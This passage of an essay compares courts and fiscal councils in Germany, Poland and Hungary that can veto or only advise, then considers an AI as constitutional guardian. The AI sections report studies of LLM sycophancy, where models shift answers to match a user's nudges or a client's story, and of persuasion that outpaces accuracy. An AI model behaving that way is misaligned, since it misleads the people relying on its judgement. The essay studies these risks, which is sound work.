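A quicker ruling would have reduced this harm. The court refused in November 2022 to suspend the law while it considered the case, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for preliminary injunction against transfer of EUR 60 billion borrowing authorisation* (2022), so the law stood for almost 21 months. But suspending a law early also does harm if the law later proves valid, and in 2022 it would have delayed energy spending during a gas crisis.

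Politicians could still change the rule itself. In March 2025 the parties whose members had brought the case joined the Social Democrats and the Greens to amend the debt brake. They exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The changes needed two-thirds of both houses, and the parties hurried them through the outgoing parliament because they expected to lack the votes in the new one.

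### Poland's unpublished judgments

Poland's constitution makes the judgments of its Constitutional Tribunal final and binding, but they take effect only when the official journal publishes them, and the prime minister's office controls the journal. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, parliament passed a law requiring the Tribunal to hear cases with at least 13 of its 15 judges, decide them by a two-thirds majority and take them in order of arrival. These rules would have long delayed any challenge to new legislation. On 9 March 2016 the Tribunal held the law unconstitutional.

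Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the judgment, saying the judges had ignored the new rules when they decided the case. The Tribunal could not itself print the judgment in the journal. Poland's Supreme Court judges declared that unpublished judgments still bound the courts, and Warsaw and some other cities promised to follow them. The Tribunal's veto had in effect become advice, followed only by those who chose to accept it.

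The government was still refusing to publish the March judgment when the Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016 and judges loyal to the governing party took control. It published the judgment only in 2018, with a note describing it as unlawful.

The Tribunal's new majority then used the veto in ways that suited the party's supporters. In October 2020 it struck down the rule that allowed abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, which accounted for almost all legal abortions in Poland. Bills to the same effect had stalled in parliament, where members who voted for them would have had to face the voters. Since 2024, the government that replaced Law and Justice has refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments, arguing that some of the Tribunal's judges hold their seats unlawfully.

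Part of this weakness was avoidable, because the government has nothing to withhold if a judgment takes effect when the judges announce it. But officials could still have ignored the judgment, and no drafting would have stopped the party from filling vacancies.

### Hungary's veto over the budget

Hungary has had both an advisory fiscal council and one with a veto. The advisory council, led by the economist George Kopits, began work in 2009. It criticised the plans of Viktor Orbán's new government in 2010, and that December the government withdrew the council's funding and dismissed its members, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*. In Mainly Macro's *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis considered the council effectively abolished.

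Hungary's 2011 constitution gave a veto to a new council made up of the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a president appointed by the head of state. Parliament could not hold its final vote on a budget until the council consented. The council had to check that, while public debt exceeded 50% of GDP, each budget planned to reduce it as a share of GDP. Tóbiás (2026) reported in *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* that Gábor Horváth, the council's president, said it could judge only this formal rule and not economic or tax policy.

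If failing the test left the country without an adopted budget at the end of March, the head of state could dissolve parliament. An analysis by Hungarian civil society groups, published by the civil liberties organisation TASZ, described the council's power to obstruct the budget as anti-democratic. The analysis drew on an opinion by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers.

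Hungary's Fiscal Council never used its veto, according to Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026). The 2026 budget suggests that the lack of vetoes is weak evidence of the budgets' quality. In May 2025 the council warned that the draft relied on overly optimistic growth assumptions and had too little in reserve, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Fiscal Council raises red flag over government 2026 draft budget plans* (2025), but in June it consented to the final vote (Fiscal Council, 2025).

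The deficit target for 2026 set by Hungary's previous government was 3.7% of GDP. In September 2026 its successor raised the target to 7.5%, after an audit put the likely deficit at 8.3%, according to Euractiv's *Un « budget de la réalité » pour remettre la Hongrie sur les rails* (2026). It also expected debt to rise from 74.6% to 77.5% of GDP. New governments tend to exaggerate the problems they inherit, but debt was still not falling as the rule required. A veto over the plan gave no control over what the government later did with it.

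The power looked more dangerous to Orbán's opponents. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Orbán's party, Fidesz, had chosen the people who appointed the council, and the central bank governor had been Orbán's finance minister. The new government feared that the council would block a budget and allow the president, whom the Fidesz majority had also elected, to dissolve parliament (Gizińska 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*).

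The debt rule would have given a hostile council room to do this. The government's 2027 budget plans to reduce debt from 77.5% to 77.2% of GDP. If a council accepted the government's debt figure but forecast the cash value of GDP 0.4% lower, the ratio would not fall, and the council could refuse consent. Forecasters often disagree by more than that, so a test that looks mechanical can depend on a judgement that nobody could prove wrong at the time.

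Tisza needed 133 seats to amend the constitution. With 132, Magyar would have had to govern under the veto. Before the election, IDM's *Scenarios for the 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections* (2026) warned that nobody could lawfully dismantle Orbán's system without two-thirds of parliament.

With 141 seats, he could remove the veto. On 13 July, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that abolished the requirement for the council's consent, and changes to ordinary law followed. During the debate, a government official called the veto an empty formality and an opposition member warned that debt could rise without it, according to Infostart's *Eltörlik a Költségvetési Tanács vétójogát* (2026). Both claims have some merit, since a veto that nobody used against a friendly government might still have restrained a different one. The council kept its right to give an opinion and gained a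 separate line in parliament's budget, which makes its funding somewhat harder to cut.

In October 2026 the council reviewed its first budget since losing its veto. It raised no fundamental objection but questioned a reserve for buying state assets, listed at one million forints with no upper limit. Horváth told Infostart (*Horváth Gábor*, 2026) that losing the veto had not changed how the council worked, and that political responsibility for the budget rightly belonged to parliament.

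The amendment also ended the terms of the president and four constitutional judges. Human rights groups that wanted the rule of law restored objected to removing the president this way, because any later government with a two-thirds majority could do the same. Hungarian courts cannot block such an amendment over its content. Fidesz had removed that power, as Népszava's *Megszavazták az alkotmánymódosítást, Orbán Viktor itt már nem lehet miniszterelnök többé* noted, so Hungary has nothing like the Colombian doctrine. Any party that wins two-thirds of the seats can therefore remove a veto.

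### Waldron's objection

When the Hungarian government abolished the veto, it argued that the budget was the responsibility of an elected parliament and should not depend on a body voters had not chosen. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed a much more careful version of this objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), which argues against strong-form review of legislation but leaves aside review of what ministers and officials do.

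Waldron's argument applies to a society that meets four conditions. Its democratic institutions, including an elected legislature, work reasonably well, and so do its courts. Most people and officials take individual and minority rights seriously, but, as Tushnet also observes, they disagree in good faith about what those rights require, for example on abortion or limits on campaign spending. Someone has to settle these questions, and Waldron asks whether it should be legislators or judges.

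He considers two kinds of reason. One kind concerns outcomes, meaning which body is more likely to decide questions about rights correctly, and he finds these reasons inconclusive or slightly in favour of legislatures. Judges must connect their conclusions to old texts and precedents, which can distract them from the moral question. When members of the British parliament debated abortion in the 1960s, they discussed the interests of women and the status of the fetus, while much of the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Roe v. Wade* concerned whether the constitution covered abortion at all.

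Reasons about process concern fairness to the people who lose. Suppose a citizen opposes a new law and asks why she should accept it. Legislators can reply that she had an equal vote in choosing them, and that the members on her side had equal votes in the chamber. Judges who strike down a law she supported can't give her this answer. When judges disagree, they also decide by majority, as in a five-to-four ruling, but far fewer people vote.

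Waldron also questions the fear of a tyrannical majority. He distinguishes the minority who lose a vote from the minority whose rights are at stake. These are often different people. Women, for example, vote on both sides of the abortion debate. Tyranny is a serious danger when the two groups are the same people and the majority doesn't care about their rights. In that case his third condition fails, and his argument no longer rules out a judicial veto.

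Germany meets Waldron's four conditions, so his objection has force there, even though the dispute was about borrowing and not individual rights. Colombia in 2009 is a more doubtful case, because prosecutors were investigating many members of its Congress for links with paramilitary groups, and Congress had broken its own rules in passing the referendum law. Waldron's argument does not protect the acts of ministers, which include many of the contracts, decrees and deportations a guardian would examine.

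### Rights and the political process

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, replied in *Freedom's Law* (1996) that majority rule deserves respect only when it treats every citizen as an equal member of the community. If a legislature takes the vote from a group, or punishes its speech, the resulting majority has no special claim to obedience. A court that correctly restores those rights therefore takes nothing away from democracy.

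Waldron accepts that democracy depends on some rights, but people disagree about which rights and how far they extend. He thinks citizens lose something when judges settle this for them, even if the judges are right, just as they would if a wise monarch introduced a better electoral system by decree. This is a good argument against letting judges settle a dispute about campaign finance rules, but a poor one when the people who lost their rights cannot vote, because the process Waldron wants to protect has already excluded them.

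John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) gives judges a narrower task that avoids most of this disagreement. Ely, an American constitutional scholar, compared them to officials who police competition in a market, who should intervene when the market stops working but should not choose the winners. Politics stops working in this sense when those in power block the channels through which others could replace them, or when a majority consistently disadvantages a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

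Colombia fits Ely's theory well, since a president was changing the rules to keep his office. The case of West Virginia's schoolchildren fits too. The German case does not, because voters who disliked the climate fund could vote against the coalition at the next election. *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom* (Waldhoff 2024) presents the limit as a protection of freedom over time, which suggests one way to extend Ely. Future taxpayers must repay today's loans but have no vote on them. However, they also inherit whatever the loans pay for, including a more stable climate, so it is not obvious whether allowing or blocking the loans treats them worse.

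Ely's theory is weakest on prejudice. Laws disadvantage burglars as a group, and nobody thinks courts should protect them from that. To explain why the law may burden burglars but not Jehovah's Witnesses, a judge has to decide which treatment is justified, which brings back the disagreement about values. The American scholar Laurence Tribe made this criticism soon after the book appeared. It applies less to vetoes that protect elections and term limits, because judges there need only identify an incumbent who is trying to avoid replacement.

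### How long courts resist majorities

All these arguments assume that courts defeat lasting majorities, which the political scientist Robert Dahl doubted. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) he counted 86 provisions of federal law that the US Supreme Court had struck down in 78 cases over 167 years. He then looked at laws less than four years old when struck down, whose supporters probably still controlled Congress. On important policies, Congress and the president usually prevailed in the end, through a new law, a constitutional amendment or a change of justices.

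Dahl attributed this to appointments. A new justice joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in a four-year term. At that rate, replacing five of the nine justices takes about nine years. The Court can resist a new governing coalition for a while, but it soon comes to share the coalition's views.

Even a temporary veto can do great harm. Congress restricted child labour in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918 by five votes to four and rejected a second attempt in 1922. Congress tried again in 1938, and in 1941 the Court upheld the new law and overruled its 1918 decision. By its own later view, the Court had wrongly blocked the first law, and correcting the mistake took 23 years and a change of justices.

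Dahl counted only federal laws. The political scientist Jonathan Casper argued in 1976 that the Court had much more influence than Dahl's count suggests, because it also strikes down state and local laws and decides what federal statutes mean. West Virginia's flag rule, for example, would not appear in Dahl's count.

Experience in the other countries broadly supports Dahl but shows that the length of the delay can vary enormously. Poland's governing party controlled the Tribunal about 14 months after winning the election. Colombia's judges resisted Uribe's government even though it had recently appointed some of them, and *More on Colombian Constitutional Court* (Persuasive Authorities, 2010) calls this surprising. A veto seems most useful against a majority that will soon face an election, because it then only has to hold until the voters can decide.

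### Politicians who rely on a veto

A veto can also change how legislators behave before the court rules. *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Justin Fox and Matthew Stephenson, 2011) models leaders who pass bold but unwise policies to impress voters. Judicial review can encourage such posturing, because a court that strikes down a bad policy spares the leader its consequences. It can also discourage posturing, because voters learn from the ruling that the policy was unjustified.

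In an invented example, a popular but harmful law would immediately win a government 10 votes in every thousand. If the law stays in force, its results lose the government 12 votes per thousand before the next election. A guardian finds such laws unconstitutional 70% of the time, and the finding itself loses the government 4 votes per thousand.

| Guardian | Expected change in votes | Does the government pass the law? |
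|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 12 = −2 | No |
| Advisory | 10 − 12 − (0.7 × 4) = −4.8 | No |
| Binding veto | 10 − (0.3 × 12) − (0.7 × 4) = +3.6 | Yes |

When a court can veto a law, the government takes credit for passing it and usually escapes its results. The court voids 70% of these laws, but the government would not have passed them without the court. An advisory guardian gives voters the same information but cannot block the law, so it discourages posturing more strongly.

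The result changes if voters never notice the harm, for instance because it falls on a small and unpopular group. Without the 12-vote loss, the law is worth 7.2 votes under either guardian, so the government passes it in both cases. The veto then stops the law 70% of the time, while advice stops it only if someone else acts.

### Costs that advice avoids and costs it keeps

An advisory guardian avoids most of Waldron's objection and most of Bickel's. Waldron sees value in having an official examine bills and publicly identify the rights they affect. Waldron's objection would apply again if legislators deferred to every finding, as Ekins thinks British legislators do to declarations of incompatibility, but they could stop deferring without changing any law.

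Mistakes and bad appointments do less harm when guardians can only advise. A warning against the 1916 child labour law would not have kept children in factories for another 20 years. If Poland's Tribunal had only been able to advise in 2020, parliament would have had to vote on abortion itself. A party that loses an election can leave critics of the next government on an advisory council, but they cannot bring that government down by refusing to consent to a budget. Advisory seats are therefore less worth capturing, though a loyal guardian can still give the government useful cover by declaring unlawful acts constitutional.

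A guardian without a veto can still face retaliation, as Hungary's first council did. Advisory and binding guardians both need secure funding, fixed terms and a legal right to publish. Fixed terms are safer to give to an adviser than to a guardian with a veto, because voters who come to distrust an adviser can ignore it until its members leave.

The main drawback of advisory power is that advice can be ignored. Portfolio's *Fegyelem helyett fogadkozás* (2026) reports that Sławomir Dudek, who leads Poland's new fiscal council, told a conference in Budapest that the government had accepted none of the 14 proposals in the council's first opinion. Poland's deficit was above 7% of GDP for the third year in a row.

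## What changes when the guardian is an AI

People run all the guardians described so far. An AI system could hold the same legal powers and still have a different effect. It would make different mistakes from a human lawyer and could review every act of a government. Officials might defer to it more than to a person, and it might be better at changing citizens' minds. Whoever controls it could change its reading of the constitution overnight. Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language.

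### Answers that depend on the question

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus two questions that the US Supreme Court had recently decided. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable are unconstitutional, and the other was whether to stop universities considering race in admissions. Each model had to write an opinion as a Supreme Court justice. The researchers varied only the method of interpretation in the instructions, and the two models gave identical answers:

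| Method in the instructions | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Should the court end race-conscious admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, with a meaning that develops over time | Yes | No |
| Originalism (the public meaning when the text was adopted), described briefly | No | Yes |
| Originalism, with a long account of how often that meaning is unclear | Yes | Yes |

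The last two rows describe the same theory, but the longer description reversed the answer on abortion. Coan and Surden write in their discussion that the models kept existing precedent on both questions under the longer description, which conflicts with the final "Yes" in their results.

Coan and Surden then gave each model standard counterarguments and asked it to rewrite its opinion. Both models reversed themselves every time. They present this as an illustration, since a proper experiment would need hundreds of runs. Both models are also now old. The counterarguments were one-sided, so a human clerk told to rewrite the opinion might have changed it too.

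Newer studies find the same tendency, usually called sycophancy, in more careful tests. In *SWAY* (2026), six models mostly agreed more with a view when the question nudged them towards it than when it nudged them away. On moral judgements the effect was four times as large for Mistral as for Claude Sonnet, and in open debates Claude Haiku leaned slightly against the nudge.

AI models may be especially easy to mislead in law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that accuracy on a legal test fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the amount of misleading material in the prompt increased, a steeper fall than on a medical test. Larger models were more likely to give way to false claims that looked authoritative. *DLawBench* (2026) reports a related problem in models that advise clients, which often accept the client's story untested and build legal support for it.

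A constitutional guardian would receive most of its information from the government it checks, so a ministry's lawyers could sway it with a well-written memorandum. Letting opponents answer would help, but if the model agrees with whoever wrote last, the order of submissions would decide the finding. Coan and Surden advise judges to ask each question in several ways and compare the answers. A guardian could do this with every act and publish all the answers, which would at least show which findings depend on wording.

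### Clear rules and hard cases

AI models do well when the law gives a definite answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not, although it had influenced the judges to some extent.

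In a later experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. He did not see this as a clear advantage, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Rigidity is more of a problem when a guardian interprets constitutional words such as "equality" or "necessary" than when it checks term limits, election dates or budget deadlines.

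Hard cases produce much less stable answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals on which the judges had split and asked three leading 2024 models who should win. They asked each question 20 times, with identical text and the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. An expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in either answer, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

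The models agreed with the real courts 46% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This is not a serious mark against them, because the judges themselves had disagreed. But the models agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of answers, so asking a second AI to confirm the first one's finding gives less reassurance than it seems to.

Using models can also hide disagreement that a panel of people would show. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 LLMs marked answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the marking rules left room for judgement, one examiner read them differently from the other two, and none of the models adopted that examiner's reading. Canada's Supreme Court published four sets of reasons on Quebec's secularism law. An AI guardian trained to match the majority of experts might publish only one,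 and readers would not learn how close the question was.

Some of the models' errors matter directly for constitutional work:

- **Exceptions.** In a test of nested legal exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 90% accuracy and GPT-5-mini to 75%, although frontier models scored 100% on a simpler rule, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026). Canada's notwithstanding clause creates a structure of this kind.
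- **Superseded law.** *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that nine model configurations scored above 70% on cases governed by the current version of a statute and below 25% on cases governed by an older one. The gap persisted in the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models. A guardian with this fault might judge Germany's 2021 borrowing by the debt rules adopted in 2025.
- **Invented sources.** Models still cite cases that do not exist, and newer versions have not steadily improved. GPT-5.1 did so more often than the best GPT-4o release of 2024, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

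The longest test of legal writing had less encouraging results than the short ones. On the exam for members of Poland's public procurement appeal body, GPT-4.1 with access to legal documents answered up to 88% of the knowledge questions correctly. But no model passed the written judgment, and scores for legal reasoning averaged below 40%, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025). Those models are out of date, so the results are better evidence of which task was harder than of what current models can do.

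Human judges are also an imperfect standard, because their political views can heavily influence their decisions, according to the research review *Man and machine* (2026). *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) finds that models' judgements of what is reasonable match ordinary people's fairly well, though the two differed significantly on many of its 25 questions. The largest practical difference may be that a court hears a dispute for months, while an AI guardian would issue a finding within minutes, with no second hearing unless someone designed one.

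### Thousands of findings

Auditors in Brazil and Indonesia could reach only some of the places they were responsible for. An AI guardian could read every decree, contract and bill on the day it appears, which would improve deterrence if it recognised breaches reliably. The minister with the road contract in the earlier example stayed honest only if the guardian caught at least 79% of corrupt contracts. A human body would struggle to review that large a share, but an AI could review every contract and would then need to recognise at least 79% of the breaches.

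*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an idea of whether models can do this, although it tests a narrower skill, checking legal citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the harder problems and wrongly objected to 11.9% of sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54.0% and wrongly objected to 5.4%. Gemini's detection rate would deter the minister, but she would go ahead at Claude's.

Reviewing everything also produces more false alarms. Suppose a government performs 10,000 acts a year and 100 are unconstitutional. A guardian with Claude's rates would correctly report 54 of them and wrongly report about 535 lawful acts, so roughly one finding in 11 would be right. With Gemini's rates, it would correctly report about 83 and wrongly report 1,178, or one in 15. Both are much better than the one in 100 expected from picking acts at random, but a journalist who investigated the first ten findings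 might well conclude that the guardian was useless.

Studies of other professions suggest that people stop responding to warnings when they receive too many. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Some dismissals were sensible, because many warnings did not apply to the patient. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept a reminder.

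Law enforcement has a similar problem with reports of suspicious bank transactions, which banks file in huge numbers partly to protect themselves. Europol (2017), in *From Suspicion to Action*, estimated that European authorities investigated only about 10% of these reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. Little research measures how ministers or legislators respond to large numbers of constitutional warnings, but they have less reason than doctors to take each one seriously, since many of them would rather not be warned.

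A guardian could publish every finding in a searchable register and highlight only the few it considers most serious and most certain. Lawyers and local newspapers could use the register, and parliament would receive a list short enough to debate. But someone would have to choose what goes on that list, and most of the guardian's influence would then come from that choice.

A larger volume of reviews also gives governments more chances to learn how the guardian works. If ministries can submit drafts or obtain a copy of the model, they can reword an unlawful decree until it passes, which is harder to do with human auditors. An AI guardian could vary its questions to keep some of the unpredictability of Brazil's audit lottery.

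### Officials who follow the advice

An adviser whose advice everyone follows has a veto in practice, because its warnings stop as many lawful and unlawful acts as a binding veto would. Whether an AI guardian would remain only advisory therefore depends partly on how officials treat advice from a computer.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The prediction conflicted with other information in the file. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first two experiments,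 with 605 and 904 people, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

The second experiment did find that people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authorities, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials may similarly be readier to accept a constitutional finding when it confirms what they already think of an act.

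Other evidence points to more deference. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job centre clerks formally made the final decision, but they changed the algorithm's result in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not set out its rules in a statute, and the government later abolished it.

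Judges have kept more independence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, where judges received a score for how likely an offender was to reoffend. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges still treated young offenders leniently despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. Introducing the scores did not clearly reduce reoffending.

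Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Researchers could measure this because they observed whether released defendants committed an offence or missed court. A constitutional finding has no comparable outcome to check, so an official who overrides one cannot easily learn whether she was right.

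The Dutch experiments and the Polish job centres differ in ways that would matter for a guardian. A clerk with a queue of people has little time to question a result and little to gain by doing so, while a cabinet minister with her own lawyers has the means and a strong motive to disagree. Officials are therefore likely to defer to an AI guardian most on minor decisions by junior staff, where its mistakes would attract the least attention, and least on the major breaches that most need correcting.

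Courts may not correct the imbalance if they use the same technology. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way. A judge who asks a similar model to assess the guardian's finding may get the same answer and mistake it for independent agreement. Fluent writing makes this mistake harder to notice. The examiners in the Polish procurement test worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could lead inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments.

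### A persuasive adviser

A guardian that can only advise depends on convincing people, and AI is now very good at that. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

How much a model persuades seems to depend on its instructions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with an LLM. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, the shift was more than 10 points larger than in conversations without that instruction. Models that talked naturally had no detectable effect.

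In the earlier example, a finding that moved 3 of every 100 voters could not remove a government that was 15 points ahead. If an AI guardian argued its case in private conversations and moved 10 of every 100, the lead would fall by 20 points and the government would lose. This is an upper limit, because a change of opinion on one issue seldom changes a vote and most citizens would never talk to the guardian.

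Such influence is less welcome if an AI can win arguments without being correct, and the evidence suggests it can. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A guardian designed to maximise its influence could therefore gain power while losing some of the accuracy that justified listening to it.

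Persuasion still works differently from a veto. A more persuasive GAO would still have failed to free the withheld funds if senators accepted its reasoning but preferred that the money stay withheld. A persuasive adviser has the most influence when an undecided public can still change the outcome, as in a referendum campaign, and much less when the people who must act have already made up their minds. The government can also respond with an equally persuasive AI.

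An AI guardian's advice can be powerful even without legal force. Voters can remove a judge's veto by amending the constitution, but an amendment can't make the guardian's arguments less persuasive. One safeguard is to let the guardian publish the same written finding for everyone, with the opposing case beside it, and forbid it to discuss pending acts with individuals. This would rule out some useful explanations, so a citizen who wants to know how a ruling affects her pension would have to ask somebody else.

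### Who decides how the model reads the constitution

A government that wants to change how a constitutional court rules has to wait for vacancies or break the law. The Polish governing party needed about 14 months to do this. How an AI guardian interprets the constitution depends on choices that a few people can change much faster. A company selects the training text and then adjusts the model's behaviour, and the body that runs the guardian writes its instructions and decides which documents it sees.

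Aldahoul and colleagues asked 40 models to vote on 1,749 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026. Every model they could place on an ideological scale fell to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Anthony Kennedy, who are moderate conservatives. But the justices were unanimous or nearly so in many of the cases, and most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. American conservatives could still reasonably doubt that a guardian built on one of these models would treat conservative governments fairly.

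Researchers disagree about where such leanings come from. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) finds that, on 32 Supreme Court cases, models strongly reflect the political leanings of their training text. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models' answers to policy questions before and after developers trained them to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The models started near the political centre in most tests and moved towards the answers of strong Democrats. Either way, a developer's choices shape how the model interprets the constitution, often without anybody intending to take a position on it.

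A model can also change without an announcement. *Confidently Wrong* reports that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on the test of nested exceptions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April 2026 under the same model name. Even if the model has improved, a guardian that changes its position on a surveillance law between March and April has to explain whether the law, the facts or the software changed.

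Posner argues that the legal arguments an AI writes may not be what produced its decision, and Coan and Surden make the same point. Outsiders can still judge whether the published reasons are legally sound, as they can with a human judge, but they need other ways to detect tampering with the system.

Existing rules cover only some of what a guardian would need. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies what to require from companies selling them LLMs. According to Lawfare, the minimum includes a document describing the model and a way for users to report certain outputs. In some cases agencies may ask for more, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Leaving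 disclosure of the system prompt optional would be a serious gap for a guardian, since Coan and Surden changed the answer on abortion by changing only the instructions.

Courts have sometimes required standards and reasons for automated decisions. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia case in which a company's secret algorithm cut the annual care budget of a woman with severe disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000. A federal court held that this violated her right to a fair process because the company had no "ascertainable standards" and gave no individual reasons. The ruling protects someone who loses a benefit, but it is less clear who could sue if a guardian wrongly cleared a government's act.

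*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes three rules for AI in US agencies that would suit an AI guardian. Each system would have a public record of its purpose, tests and versions. An update that effectively changes a rule would have to go through the procedure for changing that rule. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI against set standards.

Auditors of a constitutional guardian could run it on past acts of governments from different parties, then swap the party names and see whether the findings change. They would need to keep some test cases secret, so that nobody could tune the model to pass, and repeat each one many times, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme showed that identical questions can get different answers. These tests would not settle which method of interpretation is right. Coan and Surden's "law of conservation of judgment"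 holds that a value judgement removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. A legislature could at least choose the method openly, by a large majority, before the guardian starts work.

### What governments have actually done

Albania has made the strongest claims for an AI in public office. In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a virtual assistant that helped people get documents through its online services portal. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders completely free of corruption, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The government said that Diella would take over decisions on tenders in stages, but did not explain at the launch how people would supervise it. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. That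 December prosecutors accused senior officials at the state agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders, which shows that an AI's apparent honesty is little evidence that the people who run it are honest.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund says it trained SKAI on national law, its own rules and the board's past decisions. SKAI has more power than an adviser but less than a member with a veto, because the other members can outvote it. It votes on company business, not on whether the government has broken the constitution. Because it was trained on the board's past decisions, it may tend to repeat them.

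US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to Caputo. These are mostly tools the government uses for its own work. Ueland, the budget official nominated to lead GAO, has hinted at something closer to a guardian. FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reports that at an event in April 2026 he raised the possibility of using AI to check whether executive orders, budget office memos and other policy documents were consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Such a checker could approve a pocket rescission because the president intended it, even if GAO considered it illegal.

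## Choosing between a warning and a block: a worked comparison

Any guardian, human or AI, can wrongly forbid what the constitution permits or wrongly approve what it forbids. Clark Neily of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, makes this point about judges, according to First Things' *Is Judicial Abdication a Bigger Problem Than Judicial Activism?* A veto makes a wrong objection more harmful, while a warning lets more real breaches go ahead. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show how harmful a breach must be, compared with wrongly stopping a lawful act, before a veto is the better choice.

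### The condition for a block

Suppose the guardian has flagged an act as unconstitutional. Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier sections:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the flagged act really is unconstitutional |
| *H* | Harm if an unconstitutional act goes ahead |
| *D* | Cost of stopping a lawful act |
| *c* | Chance that a warning stops an unconstitutional act |
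| *w* | Chance that a warning stops a lawful act |
| *q* | Chance that the government obeys a block |

A warning causes a loss if an unconstitutional act goes ahead anyway or if the government drops a lawful act because of it. A block causes a loss if the government defies a correct ruling or obeys a mistaken one. The expected losses are:

Warning: *p*(1 − *c*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*wD*

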